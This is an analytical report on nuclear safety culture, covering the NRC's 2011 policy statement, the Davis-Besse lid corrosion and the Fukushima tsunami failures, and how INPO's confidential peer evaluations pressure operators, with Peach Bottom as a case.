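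While reviewing the comments, NRC staff concluded that they needed a separate trait to address complacency. Some months later, an INPO survey found strong support for "questioning attitude" among reactor workers, and the staff thought the trait would suit other licensees too. They asked the public about adding it in September 2010 and got mixed answers, but added it. Houghton admitted at the hearing that the workshop's experts had missed the trait, although it was already among INPO's principles. Link warned against applying findings from reactor staff to other kinds of licensee.

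Apostolakis said he "absolutely" didn't understand what a questioning attitude was, and wondered whether asking a colleague what had happened would count. Houghton answered that it means asking why seven times. If staff have to clean the ventilation filters in the reactor building more often than usual, somebody should want to know the reason and keep asking until they find it. Garde added that investigators can see afterwards that a questioning attitude was missing, when they reach the point where an organisation stopped asking. That is a reasonable answer for investigators, but it helps an inspector less before anything has gone wrong.

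### Should it have been a rule?

The Commission said it chose a policy statement because this was "a more effective way to engage stakeholders". It added that it held this view "at this time" and could still write a rule.

At the hearing, Maher argued that a culture cannot change by decree or to a timetable, and cited a patient safety programme in which each hospital moves at its own pace but must show continuous improvement. Apostolakis thought the NRC had no adequate way to measure something like a questioning attitude. Garde, who wanted a rule, conceded that the agency wasn't ready to enforce one. Licensees also range from reactors to clinics the size of a dental practice, so a single rule would have to be either very vague or wrong for some of them.

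The strongest argument against a rule may be Houghton's observation that the regulations already cover much of what can be ordered. NRC rules require reactor operators to correct problems that affect quality, and they prohibit retaliation against employees who raise safety concerns. The rest, such as trust, respect and curiosity, is the hardest to put in a rule. A company might also meet such a rule with posters and training records, from which an inspector could learn little about the company's underlying assumptions.

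Garde argued for a rule because, she said in substance, organisations don't really do what isn't required and measured. She said a rule would bring deadlines, definitions, training and a procedure for the inspectors stationed at each plant. She had met chief nuclear officers who considered the subject fluff, but she was more worried about small licensees. Clients still came to her with letters saying they had been fired for talking to the NRC, which she said would never happen at an operating reactor.

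A weakness of the voluntary approach is that it works best for reactor operators, who need it least. INPO pushes them, and they had already agreed among themselves in December 2010 that every station would monitor its own safety culture. Small users of radioactive material have no equivalent of INPO, and most of them answer to state regulators, whom the NRC can only encourage.

Commissioner Kristine Svinicki doubted that the choice between a policy statement and a rule would matter much after an accident, because legislators would then examine the NRC's regulations as a whole. The chairman, Gregory Jaczko, said he leaned towards Garde's view but wanted some experience with the statement first. Garde was willing to try the statement and suggested reviewing the question in five years.

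David Lochbaum of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, made a blunter criticism in *NRC and Safety Culture* (2014). He pointed out that the NRC calls a positive safety culture important but does not require anyone to have one, so a plant with none of the nine traits is as acceptable to the agency as a plant with all of them. He is right about the policy statement, and the NRC confirmed in its own press release that the statement imposes no requirements. The criticism is less fair as a description of US regulation, because a plant with none of the traits would soon break binding rules on corrective action, procedures or retaliation.

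Lochbaum also applied the traits to the NRC, which had included organisations "overseeing" nuclear activities in its expectations. He had obtained a report by a focus group at the agency's regional office in Texas, which followed up a 2009 survey of the NRC's own safety culture. Staff described speaking to a senior manager in confidence about their supervisor, who then promptly confronted them. One said that the unwritten policy on formal disagreement was "you will not — not concur". The group's members may not speak for the whole agency, but the 1996 statement tells licensees to take complaints like theirs seriously.

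The NRC can press a company to act on an expectation it cannot enforce. *Palisades Nuclear Plant* (2026), the NRC's letter of 13 October to the company preparing to restart that Michigan plant, reported no violations. It found that most staff felt free to speak up, but that people in the supply chain and quality assurance departments hesitated to raise concerns for fear of retaliation. The NRC cited the 1996 statement and called this a chilled work environment, one that makes a group less willing to report safety or regulatory concerns. It asked the company to tell the workforce about the letter, have independent specialists evaluate the problem, and send a plan within 30 days.

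These were requests, but they were public and came from the agency that licenses the plant, so a company would need a good reason to refuse. But the NRC noted that the plant's managers already had signs of the problem from their own reporting systems and had not managed to fix it.

### Countries that require it

The IAEA is stricter about safety culture than the NRC. Its *Leadership and Management for Safety* (2016), usually called GSR Part 2, requires everyone from senior managers down to foster a strong safety culture. Senior managers must also commission regular assessments of safety culture and of leadership for safety, including independent ones. But the IAEA cannot impose these requirements on a country's plants. Its standards bind its own operations and those it assists; otherwise, each government decides whether to write them into national law.

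The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission did something similar in 2018, when it issued a regulatory document that requires nuclear power plants to assess their safety culture at least every five years. The document binds an operator once the Commission makes it part of the operator's licence.

The IAEA and Canada require companies to examine their culture and act on what they find, but neither sets a minimum score. This avoids most of Apostolakis's objection, because the regulator can check that an assessment was competent without grading anyone's values. It also gives Garde some of what she wanted, a duty and a deadline. However, a company can carry out an assessment on schedule and learn nothing from it. For US reactors the practical difference is probably modest, since the industry has committed itself to similar monitoring, but operators made that commitment to one another and could withdraw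 it.

### Nine traits and ten

By 2011 a US plant manager had to deal with several sets of terms for safety culture. INPO had principles and attributes, NRC inspectors had "components" and "aspects", the new policy statement had traits, and the IAEA had its own list of characteristics. An inspector's comment about one of the NRC's aspects did not correspond exactly to the terms a plant used for its own reviews. The industry had asked for a common set of terms before work on the policy statement began, but the NRC postponed developing one until the statement was finished.

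The result was *Safety Culture Common Language*, which the NRC numbers NUREG-2165. According to the NRC, a panel from INPO, NEI and the agency's regional and head offices met in December 2011 and sorted terms from the existing lists under the nine traits. The panel decided that decision-making was equally important and added it as a tenth trait. In April 2012 they divided the ten traits into the 40 attributes, and at two further workshops they wrote examples and agreed on the meanings of words such as "leader" and "manager". INPO published the traits and attributes as its own list.

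The 2010 workshop had already covered parts of decision-making under other traits. Participants put the distinction between allowable and prudent choices under leadership, and not proceeding when uncertain under personal responsibility. The later panel, which focused on nuclear power, grouped such items under a single decision-making heading.

The NRC's policy still has nine traits because the Commission adopted it six months before that panel met, and only the Commission can amend it. The common language is a staff document, which the NRC says is for information and is "not a statement of policy". The two are consistent because the Commission had said its list might be incomplete. NRC staff use all ten traits at reactors.

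### The policy in late 2026

The statement remains in effect. The NRC's *Commission Policy Statements*, a list last updated on 27 August 2026, includes the 1989, 1996 and 2011 statements under safety culture. The list notes amendments to some other policies but gives only the original dates for these three.

In a letter of 18 September, the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) counted 47 regulations and 71 guidance documents that the NRC is revising under an executive order, and asked whether the agency had considered the combined effect of the revisions on safety. The Commission has also approved cuts of about 38 per cent in the resources for safety inspections at large reactors, according to *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), an article by the law firm Morgan Lewis. The cuts could weaken the policy statement in practice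 without changing its wording, because the NRC promised in 2011 to judge culture only through performance, and it learns about performance largely from inspections.

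## What does a failure of safety culture look like?

A plant can have a weak safety culture for years while staying within most of its legal limits and earning good ratings. That happened at Davis-Besse, a reactor in Ohio, where acid ate through the steel lid of the reactor vessel while staff kept cleaning up the traces it left. The damage did not cause an accident. At Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, three reactors melted down, and investigators blamed the regulator's culture as well as the operator's.

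### A hole in the reactor's lid

In early March 2002, while Davis-Besse was shut down for refuelling, contractors were repairing a cracked nozzle, one of 69 metal tubes that pass through the reactor's lid. As they withdrew their cutting machine, the nozzle tipped sideways. About 17 centimetres of steel should have held it in place, but on one side the steel was gone. Staff found a cavity the size of a pineapple that went through the lid to its lining, a layer of stainless steel about five millimetres thick. The lining had been holding back water at nearly 150 times atmospheric pressure, which it was not designed to do. It had bulged slightly and begun to crack.

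Most of this account comes from two reports, the NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* of September 2002 and GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004). GAO, then the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, called the damage the most serious safety issue at a US commercial nuclear plant since Three Mile Island. If the lining had burst, cooling water would have poured out of the reactor, and only the emergency systems could have kept the fuel from melting. The NRC later estimated that the lid would have lasted another two to thirteen months, but cautioned that it knew little about how fast the cracks and corrosion were growing.

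Reactors of this type have boric acid in their cooling water because boron absorbs neutrons, which helps control the reaction. At Davis-Besse, a lengthwise crack in one nozzle let some of this water seep out onto the lid. Plant engineers expected leaking water to flash into steam and leave dry crystals, which barely corrode steel. But as water evaporates, the remaining acid becomes more concentrated and can stay wet under a dry crust. GAO's consultants thought this had happened. A 1987 industry study had already concluded that concentrated acid could corrode steel by up to ten centimetres a year.

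FirstEnergy, the company that ran the plant, later estimated the leak at about a tenth of a litre a minute, one-fortieth of the NRC's limit for leaks of unknown origin. The plant's licence allowed no leakage through the lid or its nozzles, but staff could not easily tell such a small leak from ordinary ones at valves and joints.

### The signs, and how staff explained them

NRC inspectors concluded that the corrosion had gone unnoticed for at least four years. During the 1996 refuelling, an engineer found rust-coloured boric acid on the lid. Dry boric acid is white, and a red or brown colour suggests that steel is corroding. The engineer could see only 50 to 60 per cent of the lid through small openings, and reported that it was hard to tell whether the acid came from a nozzle or from the bolted joints above the lid. The plant left the report open for nearly three years, then closed it, partly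 because it assumed that dry acid on a hot lid would do no harm.

The bolted joints were a reasonable first guess, because they often leaked at plants of this design. But staff found no leaking joints in 1996 and only minor leaks in 1998, while the deposits kept growing. They decided the acid was left over from earlier years and took its brown colour as a sign of age.

By 2000, the people filming the lid described "mountains" of boron, and their camera got stuck in it. Red deposits had run out of the mouse-holes. An engineer arranged to wash the lid with hot water, but others removed the equipment after one day without consulting the engineer leading the work. The lid went back towards the reactor that same day, on schedule, with acid still on it. The plant's quality auditors then praised the engineers' "noteworthy persistence" in cleaning it thoroughly. The auditors had relied on a written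 report and had not looked at the lid or the videotapes.

Acid was also drifting through the containment building, the sealed structure around the reactor, and clogging its air coolers. The coolers had seldom needed cleaning before 1998, but staff cleaned them 28 times between November 1998 and May 2001. At first they blamed a relief valve, which was in fact leaking, and they fixed it in May 1999. But the unexplained leakage then settled at about three times its old level, and the coolers needed 11 more cleanings. By then the job was so routine that the engineer responsible started the paperwork for the next cleaning as soon as one ended, and technicians scheduled other work to coincide with it.

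The clearest sign came from the radiation monitors, which sample the air in the building to detect leaks from the reactor. Their filters usually lasted a month, but now they sometimes clogged within a day. In May 1999 the filters began to collect rust, and a laboratory concluded that it had probably come from a very small steam leak. Like the crew with the low gauge, the staff had come to regard the instrument as the problem. The company moved the sampling points, installed large air filters in the building, and asked the NRC to relax a rule that could force a shutdown when monitors were out of service. The NRC agreed. The NRC task force read three of the plant's internal reports on the monitors and found no discussion in them of whether the monitors were detecting a leak.

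The plant had already experienced boric acid corrosion in 1998, when the acid attacked three nuts on a valve, dissolving one completely and 93 per cent of another. The NRC cited the company for a violation, and the company's response included an hour of training that covered what red and brown deposits mean. Some of the people who cleaned the reactor lid in 2000 had taken this training. In May 2001 a Davis-Besse engineer presented the lessons of the valve at an industry workshop and ended with a slide that read "May your boric acid always be white!", although the acid on the plant's own lid was red.

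Staff knew that nozzles would crack eventually. According to Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, they expected cracks to appear at other plants first because theirs was relatively new. The NRC told the company that its attitude toward cracking had been that it "can't happen".

INPO's ten traits give names to these failures:

| Warning or weakness | What the plant did | Trait that was missing |
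|---|---|---|
| Rust-coloured acid on the lid | Blamed old leaks from the joints above | Questioning attitude |
| Clogged air coolers | Made cleaning a routine job | Problem identification and resolution |
| Rust in the monitor filters | Moved the sampling points and sought a looser rule | Decision-making |
| Acid still on the lid after a day's washing | Put the lid back on schedule | Leadership accountability |
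| Mouse-holes too small for a proper inspection | Put off larger openings at least eleven times, mainly because of cost | Leadership accountability |
| Valve nuts dissolved by acid | Gave some of the staff an hour's training | Continuous learning |
| A checklist for recording corrosion | Often left it incomplete, because engineers saw little value in it | Work processes |
| A concern about how well staff had cleaned the lid | Apparently did not process it through the employee concerns programme | Environment for raising concerns |

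The match is close partly because INPO wrote its first list with Davis-Besse in mind. The match does not show that anyone using the list in 1999 would have picked out this plant. A later section considers whether such diagnoses are hindsight.

Fear explains only the last row of the table. In most of the other rows, staff had seen the warning sign and believed they understood it. They also had less time to think about it as the number of engineers fell from 218 to 123 between 1991 and 2001 and engineering spending fell by almost 60 per cent after inflation. Whoever reported a problem often had to solve it, so overworked engineers had a reason not to report problems.

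### The postponed inspection

In spring 2001, the Oconee plant in South Carolina found cracks running around its nozzles. Such cracks are more dangerous than lengthwise ones because the nozzle can break off and shoot out of the lid. That August, the NRC asked the operators of similar reactors to inspect their nozzles by 31 December or explain why they could safely wait. FirstEnergy wanted to wait for its refuelling shutdown at the end of March 2002.

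The NRC had good reason to refuse. All six other reactors from the same manufacturer had cracked nozzles and leaks. In September, NRC staff judged that Davis-Besse met only one of the five safety principles they were applying, and the agency drafted an order to shut the plant down. In late November, FirstEnergy offered to shut the reactor down by 16 February and to take precautions in the meantime, such as running it slightly cooler. The NRC accepted. One of its officials described the precautions to GAO as "window dressing". The most useful precaution was a promise to assign an operator to start emergency cooling if a nozzle failed, but the NRC later learned that this operator would have had other duties.

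NRC staff also estimated a 1 in 50 chance per year that a nozzle would fail and cause a loss of cooling water, and a 1 in 370 chance that such a loss would damage the core. Multiplied together, these give a core damage risk of about 1 in 18,500 per year. Under the guidance the staff were using, the agency would not normally approve a change that added more than 1 in 100,000. Officials replied that the extra risk would last only seven weeks and that they had accepted higher risks elsewhere. But the estimate left out corrosion of the lid, so GAO's consultants considered it too low.

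The officials' standard of proof is harder to defend. They believed they needed direct evidence of a leak to order a shutdown, which nobody could get without shutting the plant down to look. In August the NRC had asked the company to show that waiting was safe, but by November it was in effect asking its own staff to prove the danger. INPO's later rule on conservative decisions would have kept the burden of proof on the company.

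The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had made its decision largely to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. The NRC denied this. GAO could not settle the matter from the records because the NRC had not documented the meeting where it made the decision.

### Good ratings

The NRC had missed the problem for years before it agreed to the delay. Its resident inspectors, who work at the plant full-time, knew about the coolers, the filters and the leakage. A company official said that in 2000 he had shown one of them photographs of the rust-coloured acid on the lid. The inspector did not remember the pictures and told GAO that he would not have thought them important. He assumed the company would clean the lid.

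His superiors thought well of the plant too. The NRC called FirstEnergy a "good performer", and from 2000, when it began grading plants by colour, it gave Davis-Besse only green, the best grade. These ratings helped to keep the problem hidden. Good performers got fewer inspections, and the regional office was busy with plants that were visibly in trouble. Under the new system, inspectors also left the leakage out of their reports because it was below the limit.

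INPO had missed it as well, as its president acknowledged in a letter to the NRC. According to Ideastream Public Media (2002), INPO concluded in a leaked report that the event's root cause was putting production ahead of safety, and it warned other companies that they might have the same problem.

### What it cost

Davis-Besse stayed shut for two years. The company spent about $640 million on repairs, a new lid and replacement electricity, compared with about $60 million for an ordinary refuelling. It also replaced the plant's managers and hired Performance, Safety, and Health Associates to review the plant's safety culture (*Safety Culture Evaluation of the Davis-Besse Nuclear Power Station*, 2003). In February 2004 the NRC still doubted that the improvements would last. It approved the restart a month later on condition that independent assessors examine the culture every year for five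 years. The NRC also changed how it inspects all reactors, as a later section explains.

The NRC fined FirstEnergy more than $5 million, according to the agency's summary *Improvements Resulting From Davis-Besse Incident*. In 2006 the company also agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution, and accepted that the government could prove its employees had knowingly misled the NRC about the condition of the lid. Juries later convicted two former employees over what they had told the agency in autumn 2001, when it was deciding whether the inspection could wait.

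### Fukushima: a warning on paper

On 11 March 2011, an earthquake off north-eastern Japan cut the Fukushima Daiichi plant off from the electricity grid. The reactors shut down and emergency generators started. Less than an hour later, a tsunami about 14 metres high flooded the plant and knocked out most of the generators. Three reactors lost the power needed for cooling, and decay heat melted their fuel.

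The operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had designed the plant's defences for a wave of less than six metres. In 2008 its engineers used a government panel's assessment of where large earthquakes might occur to calculate that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the site. Senior managers doubted the assessment and asked a civil engineering society to study the method. They built no new defences in the meantime, and TEPCO gave the regulator the figure only four days before the disaster.

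An independent commission set up by Japan's parliament, the Diet, reported in 2012 that TEPCO and the regulator had known since 2006 that a tsunami higher than the plant's ground level could cut off all its power. The regulator had let the company decide when to deal with the risk. The commission's chairman, the physician Kiyoshi Kurokawa, called the accident "a profoundly manmade disaster" that people could and should have foreseen and prevented. The National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2014), by a committee advising the US government, quotes him and also concludes that neither body took strong and timely action on tsunami standards.

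Asking for more study of an uncertain estimate can be sensible, but TEPCO kept running the plant unprotected while it waited. People still disagree about whether its managers should have known better. In March 2025 Japan's Supreme Court upheld the acquittal of two former TEPCO vice-presidents on charges of criminal negligence, after lower courts had found that they could not have foreseen a tsunami of that size. The threshold for a criminal conviction is high, though, and a company can fall well short of INPO's standard for cautious decisions without anyone in it committing a crime.

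The committee found other signs of a weak culture. TEPCO had admitted falsifying reports to its regulator in 29 cases between 1988 and 1998. After the attacks of September 2001, the NRC had told US plants to prepare for events beyond those they were designed for. Japanese regulators did not pass these requirements on to Japanese plants, even after they became public, and TEPCO did not find out about them on its own.

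### Was it "made in Japan"?

In his preface to the English version of the commission's report, Kurokawa called the accident a disaster "Made in Japan". He traced it beyond TEPCO and the regulator to habits he saw in Japanese culture generally, including reflexive obedience, reluctance to question authority, loyalty to the group and insularity. He thought other Japanese people in the same posts might well have done the same.

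Gerald Curtis, a political scientist at Columbia University who specialises in Japan, objected in the *Financial Times* that July. He argued that if culture explains what people did, nobody has to take responsibility for it. Individuals had made those choices and could have chosen differently. He added that the commission's own members were Japanese and had attacked authority in the strongest terms.

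Curtis's argument seems stronger. The Onagawa plant, which belongs to another Japanese company, was closer to the earthquake and was hit by a tsunami of similar height. Its builders had put it nearly 15 metres above sea level, and its reactors shut down safely. National culture cannot explain why one company built high and the other did not raise its defences. Similar failures also happen outside Japan. The staff at Davis-Besse, in Ohio, also failed to question a comfortable assumption or learn from other plants. Kurokawa was right that replacing a few individuals might not have changed much, but the reasons lay in how TEPCO and its regulator worked together rather than in national culture.

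### The regulator's own culture

That regulator was the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency. It belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, although the government maintained that the law kept the two functions separate. Retiring officials took jobs in the industry, a practice known as *amakudari*, or "descent from heaven". Experts also moved from companies into government. Some movement was hard to avoid because few people understood the technology. But the agency lacked full-time technical experts and relied largely on current and former industry engineers to write its rules.

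The Diet commission called the result regulatory capture, meaning that a regulator serves the companies it regulates ahead of the public. It found that the agency had put off new regulations and let operators apply others voluntarily. Officials and companies had also told the public for years that nuclear power was completely safe. The National Research Council committee said this "safety myth" had stifled honest discussion of the risks. The myth would also have made it awkward to order improvements, since ordering a higher sea wall would imply that the old one might not be enough.

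INSAG's 1991 account gave most of the duties to the operating company, but Fukushima shows why the regulator needs the same habits. A company learns from its regulator's behaviour which problems it can postpone. If the regulator doesn't question the company's assumptions either, nobody outside the company may be able to. The committee concluded that a strong safety culture at plants also depends on a strong and independent regulator.

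Japan replaced the agency in 2012 with a more independent one and placed restrictions on its officials moving to the industry or to the ministries that promote nuclear power. But a law on independence cannot give a regulator a questioning attitude, and the NRC lacked one at Davis-Besse. It had no duty to promote nuclear power, yet it accepted the industry's view of nozzle cracking without checking several of the main assumptions. Its inspectors trusted a company with a good record to explain its own leaks.

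GAO and the NRC disagreed about how far a regulator should go in looking for bad habits at a plant. In 2004 GAO recommended that the NRC find ways to spot deteriorating safety earlier, including changes in a company's approach to safety. The NRC refused, arguing that this would involve it in managing the plants. GAO answered that the NRC could watch for such changes without telling companies how to run their plants.

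### How a warning becomes normal

The sociologist Diane Vaughan described a similar pattern in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle that broke apart in 1986. Engineers had repeatedly found damage to the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets. Each time, they analysed the damage and judged the risk acceptable, and the shuttle flew again. Each safe flight made the next case of damage look more ordinary. Vaughan called this the *normalisation of deviance*, in which people in an organisation gradually come to accept something that once counted as a problem under their own standards.

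Davis-Besse fits this description closely. Staff saw the first clogged cooler as an anomaly, but by the time they had cleaned the coolers twenty times, they saw the clogging as ordinary maintenance. The NRC task force wrote that the symptoms had become "so much a part of the normal routine" that the plant did not correct their causes. Staff also compared each new deposit with the last one instead of with a clean lid, so the lid could get steadily worse without looking very different from the year before.

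Fukushima fits this pattern less well. TEPCO's managers got used to running the plant without resolving the question of tsunami risk, rather than to a series of larger and larger waves that did no harm. Each year without a tsunami made running the plant this way seem more reasonable, although it gave them almost no information about a wave that might come once in several centuries.

People at both companies also lied to their regulators, but the hole in the lid and the low sea wall came from a long series of other decisions, such as to clean a filter, close a report or commission another study. Each decision seemed defensible to the people who made it. Managers at Davis-Besse put off larger inspection openings eleven times without ever having to decide whether to run a reactor with a hole in its lid.

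## How does INPO get plants to meet its standards?

INPO sends teams of its own staff and people from other plants to visit each site, grade it, and report to the chief executive of the company that runs it. These evaluations depend on outsiders to question what a plant's staff have grown used to. The staff at Davis-Besse were used to cleaning the air coolers, but an engineer from another plant might have asked why they kept clogging. INPO has no legal powers, so it relies on pressure from other operators and their insurer, and on everyone knowing that the NRC can fine a company or shut its reactors.

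### Who belongs

Throughout INPO's existence, every company licensed to build or run a commercial nuclear plant in the United States has been a member. INPO describes the arrangement in *The Role of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (2025), which it wrote for the US government's report under an international safety treaty. INPO has 22 members, whose dues depend on how many sites and reactors they have and supply most of its budget of about $110 million. Its board consists of its own chief executive and those of member companies.

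About a third of INPO's technical staff are on loan from the industry, usually for 18 to 24 months. INPO also expected to borrow about 650 people in 2025 for short assignments such as evaluations. These people see how other plants do the same work they do, and INPO spreads good practice partly through what they take back to their employers.

### How a visiting team grades a plant

INPO writes its standards with the industry and sets them higher than the law requires. They cover 15 areas of a plant's work. After a serious event or a worrying trend, INPO can add recommendations that every member must act on, and teams later check whether each plant has done so.

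INPO sends a team to each plant about every two years. Full reviews, which also count as WANO peer reviews, alternate with smaller visits, so a plant should have a full review roughly every four years. A full review team of about 18 to 25 people examines subjects such as operations, maintenance, engineering, fire protection, leadership and safety culture. The team watches people work, puts control room crews through simulated emergencies, and observes refuelling outages when it can. The core team for a smaller visit has four people, including one from another company, but INPO enlarges it for a plant with a weaker record.

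Bradshaw (2021), a union representative for workers at the Nine Mile Point plant in New York State, described one INPO visit. Twenty evaluators spent two weeks following jobs across the site, then reported five strengths and two areas for improvement. The site had a grade of 2, and staff hoped for a 1, the best grade. Bradshaw gave the scale as 1 to 4, but it runs from 1 to 5, according to INPO's 2025 account.

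The team presents its results in person to the company's chief executive at an exit meeting, where it also discusses safety culture. It often adds impressions it cannot fully document, hoping the company will deal with a problem before it affects the plant's performance.

Plants can decline in the two years between INPO's visits. Before 2014, nearly a dozen plants on average declined within a few years of an evaluation, according to WANO (2017). INPO now also monitors plants continuously. Each of its monitoring leaders follows about six stations, studies the data they send in, and talks to their managers. INPO then sorts stations by how much attention they need, from routine contact for the best to a recovery plan with outside help for the worst. In the interview *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026), Place, an INPO executive, said that just under 70 per cent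 of stations needed only routine contact. INPO wants to raise that share to 90 per cent by 2030.

### In front of other chief executives

A bad grade is more embarrassing when one's peers know about it. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) describes how INPO used this at a private annual meeting, where its president showed chief executives how each company's plants had scored. INPO still holds an annual conference for chief executives, but it now treats plant-specific details of evaluations as private, so any comparison there is presumably limited to overall grades.

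If a company doesn't respond, INPO's chief executive speaks to the company's chief executive and then, if necessary, to its board of directors. INPO's board can also ask the company's executives to appear before it. As a last step, INPO can suspend the company's membership.

Sometimes persuasion has been enough. In its first 15 years, INPO persuaded some companies to shut plants down, or delay starting them, until they resolved particular safety problems. James Ellis, then INPO's president, gave this account in 2010 to the presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*.

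### Training

INPO also oversees the accreditation of the programmes that train plant staff. Its own people review each programme, but a separate National Nuclear Accrediting Board decides whether to accredit it. Five members, drawn from a pool of 16 to 24, hear each case, and three of the five come from outside the nuclear utilities. The pool includes people from universities, people from training departments in other industries, and NRC nominees. The board decides on renewal every six years, and it can put a programme on probation or withdraw its accreditation.

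According to Place, accreditation is the only INPO activity directly tied to NRC regulation. The NRC has had a binding rule on training since 1993, and it checks every year that the accreditation process meets the rule's intent. A plant that lost its accreditation would therefore probably have to answer to the NRC as well as to its peers.

### Why operators police one another

Companies don't usually pay an organisation to criticise them. Rees explains that nuclear operators began to do so after Three Mile Island, when they realised that the public and politicians would not distinguish a careful company from a careless one. He calls the operators "hostages of each other" because an accident at the worst-run plant could close the best-run plant, and the best plant's owner could not prevent this by improving its own operations. That owner therefore had a reason to want someone to inspect the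 worst plant, and had to accept inspection in return.

Rees, who conducted well over a hundred interviews, called the result "communitarian regulation". He meant that the operators came to see themselves as a community with shared standards and were ashamed to fall short of them. It helped that there were few operators, they ran similar plants, and most sold electricity in separate territories and so had little reason to keep secrets from one another.

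Later events support the premise. After Fukushima, other Japanese companies had to stop their reactors too, and Germany closed eight of its own within months. Place gave a similar reason in 2026 for bringing new reactor companies into INPO's work, saying that a significant event at any plant, including theirs, causes trouble for the whole industry.

### What an accident would cost everyone else

Operators also have money at stake in one another's safety. The 1957 Price-Anderson Act limits what they owe the public after an accident and determines who pays. Each large plant must carry private liability insurance, currently $500 million. If claims exceed that, every operator in the country pays a share for each of its reactors, no matter whose reactor had the accident. These payments are called *retrospective premiums* because companies owe them only after an accident.

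The maximum is currently about $158 million per reactor for each accident, payable at up to about $25 million a year. A company with ten reactors could therefore owe almost $1.6 billion for an accident at another company's plant.

Reddy, in an essay on whether insurance could make AI developers safer, argues that INPO emerged partly because operators saw that they could have to pay for other companies' negligence. This seems a weak explanation of INPO's founding. In 1979 these payments, called retrospective premiums, could not exceed $5 million per reactor, and Congress did not raise the limit to $63 million until 1988. No operator has ever had to pay one, since ordinary insurance covered the claims from Three Mile Island. The operators who founded INPO had much more to lose if the public turned against nuclear power. The risk of having to pay for another company's accident is a stronger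 motive today than it was then.

A second kind of insurance, more directly connected to INPO, comes from Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual company owned by the operators it insures. It covers damage to their plants and the cost of replacement electricity during long shutdowns. Its members have told INPO to send NEIL their evaluation reports, which NEIL reads for problems that could affect whether it will insure them. By 1984, NEIL had made access to these reports a condition of insuring at least one company, the Philadelphia Electric Company, which ran Peach Bottom.

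INPO confirms that its evaluation results affect what members pay for insurance but gives no figures, so it is hard to tell how much a better grade saves a plant. NEIL's access to the evaluation reports, which the public cannot read, may matter more than the discount, because NEIL can refuse to insure a plant.

### Peach Bottom

Rees's argument explains why well-run companies want to discipline a badly run one, but not why the badly run one would obey. Philadelphia Electric did not obey INPO, which had been warning it for more than two years when the NRC discovered in 1987 that the company's operators were sleeping on duty.

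Zack Pate, INPO's president, recounted the history in a confidential letter to a committee of the company's directors in January 1988. Austin (1988), the company's president, forwarded the letter to the NRC. After an evaluation in December 1984, INPO told Austin and the chief executive, James Everett, that performance at the plant was declining. Supervisors were unwilling to correct people, and managers there expected their superiors to overrule them if they tried to be strict. INPO was already using the word "culture" for the problem.

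A year later, INPO gave the plant a 5. Pate wrote to Everett that standards there were "unacceptably low". According to a chronology by Three Mile Island Alert, he also warned that performance would not improve until Everett personally acknowledged the problem. Everett's managers were defensive at the exit meeting, so Pate wrote again. In April 1986 he sent a small team to check on progress and met Everett and Austin privately.

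In June 1986 the NRC fined the company $200,000 for a series of operator errors and described the operations staff as generally complacent. INPO evaluated the plant again in October, found some improvement, and raised its grade to 4. The NRC's chairman met Everett privately in November.

Neither organisation had discovered what the crews were doing. Late in 1986 the company hired six engineers from General Electric and assigned them to the shifts to make the operators more professional. The engineers told the company's managers what they saw and, when nothing changed, told the NRC. According to the NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987), the tip arrived on 24 March 1987, and a week later the agency ordered the company to shut down the plant's one running reactor within 36 hours. The other was already shut for refuelling. *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's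 Plan for Restart* (1988) explains the legal ground for the order, which was that the NRC no longer had reasonable assurance that the company would run the plant safely.

When the company interviewed people who had worked there, at least one described a time when everyone in the control room was asleep. Others had seen operators playing video games and fighting with rubber bands. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Naughty and Nice Nuclear Nappers* calls this a deliberate practice that managers knew about and tolerated. Pate also concluded that the shift superintendents had condoned it.

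INPO kept pressing the company after the shutdown, at first with little success. At Everett's request, it formed a panel of five industry advisers, but the company sent its recovery plan to the NRC without reviewing it properly with them. In September, executives told the NRC's commissioners that the problems were mainly at the plant, though INPO had told them that the causes were in their own offices. That month INPO evaluated the plant again and returned its rating to 5. By Pate's account, Everett asked INPO's team in October why they were telling him about all these problems when the company had just reorganised.

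In his January letter, Pate applied all the pressure he still could. He told the directors that operators and plant managers had lost their jobs while nobody at headquarters had been held to account, and that operators elsewhere would notice. He wanted every director to read the letter, and he asked the company to show it to NEIL, the plant's co-owners, and the NRC's chairman. In his covering note to the NRC, Austin accepted that management was fully responsible but said the letter raised "no new substantive issues".

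Austin and Everett had left their posts by April 1989, when the commissioners allowed the plant to restart. According to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*, NRC staff were satisfied that the company had dealt with the root causes. The agency had also fined the company $1.25 million, its largest penalty up to then. *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company* (Stello, 1988) had also proposed action against individual members of the shift crews, which INPO had no power to take.

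INPO saw early that Peach Bottom's problems started at headquarters, and its president said so to the people responsible. But INPO could not make them act, even by giving the plant its worst grade. The directors heard INPO's case in person only after the NRC had shut the plant. INPO's evaluators had also missed the most alarming behaviour, crews sleeping on shift, perhaps because crews stayed awake while a visiting team was watching. Both INPO and the NRC depended on six contractors who were willing to report what they had seen.

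### Who checks INPO?

INPO's evaluations are confidential, so people who live near a plant can't find out its grade. INPO says workers speak frankly to evaluators only if they trust them to use the information privately and constructively. Members must not pass the reports to outsiders or use them to gain a competitive advantage, and should keep them out of lawsuits. In 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the NRC could withhold INPO reports from a campaign group that had requested them, because INPO had supplied them voluntarily and did not normally publish them.

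INPO is probably right that publication would make the reports blander. But secrecy makes it hard for independent researchers to test whether plants rated 1 are safer than plants rated 3. The NRC can see more than the public. Its staff may observe some evaluations if the company agrees, and if INPO learns of a violation that the company has not reported, it must make sure the NRC is told.

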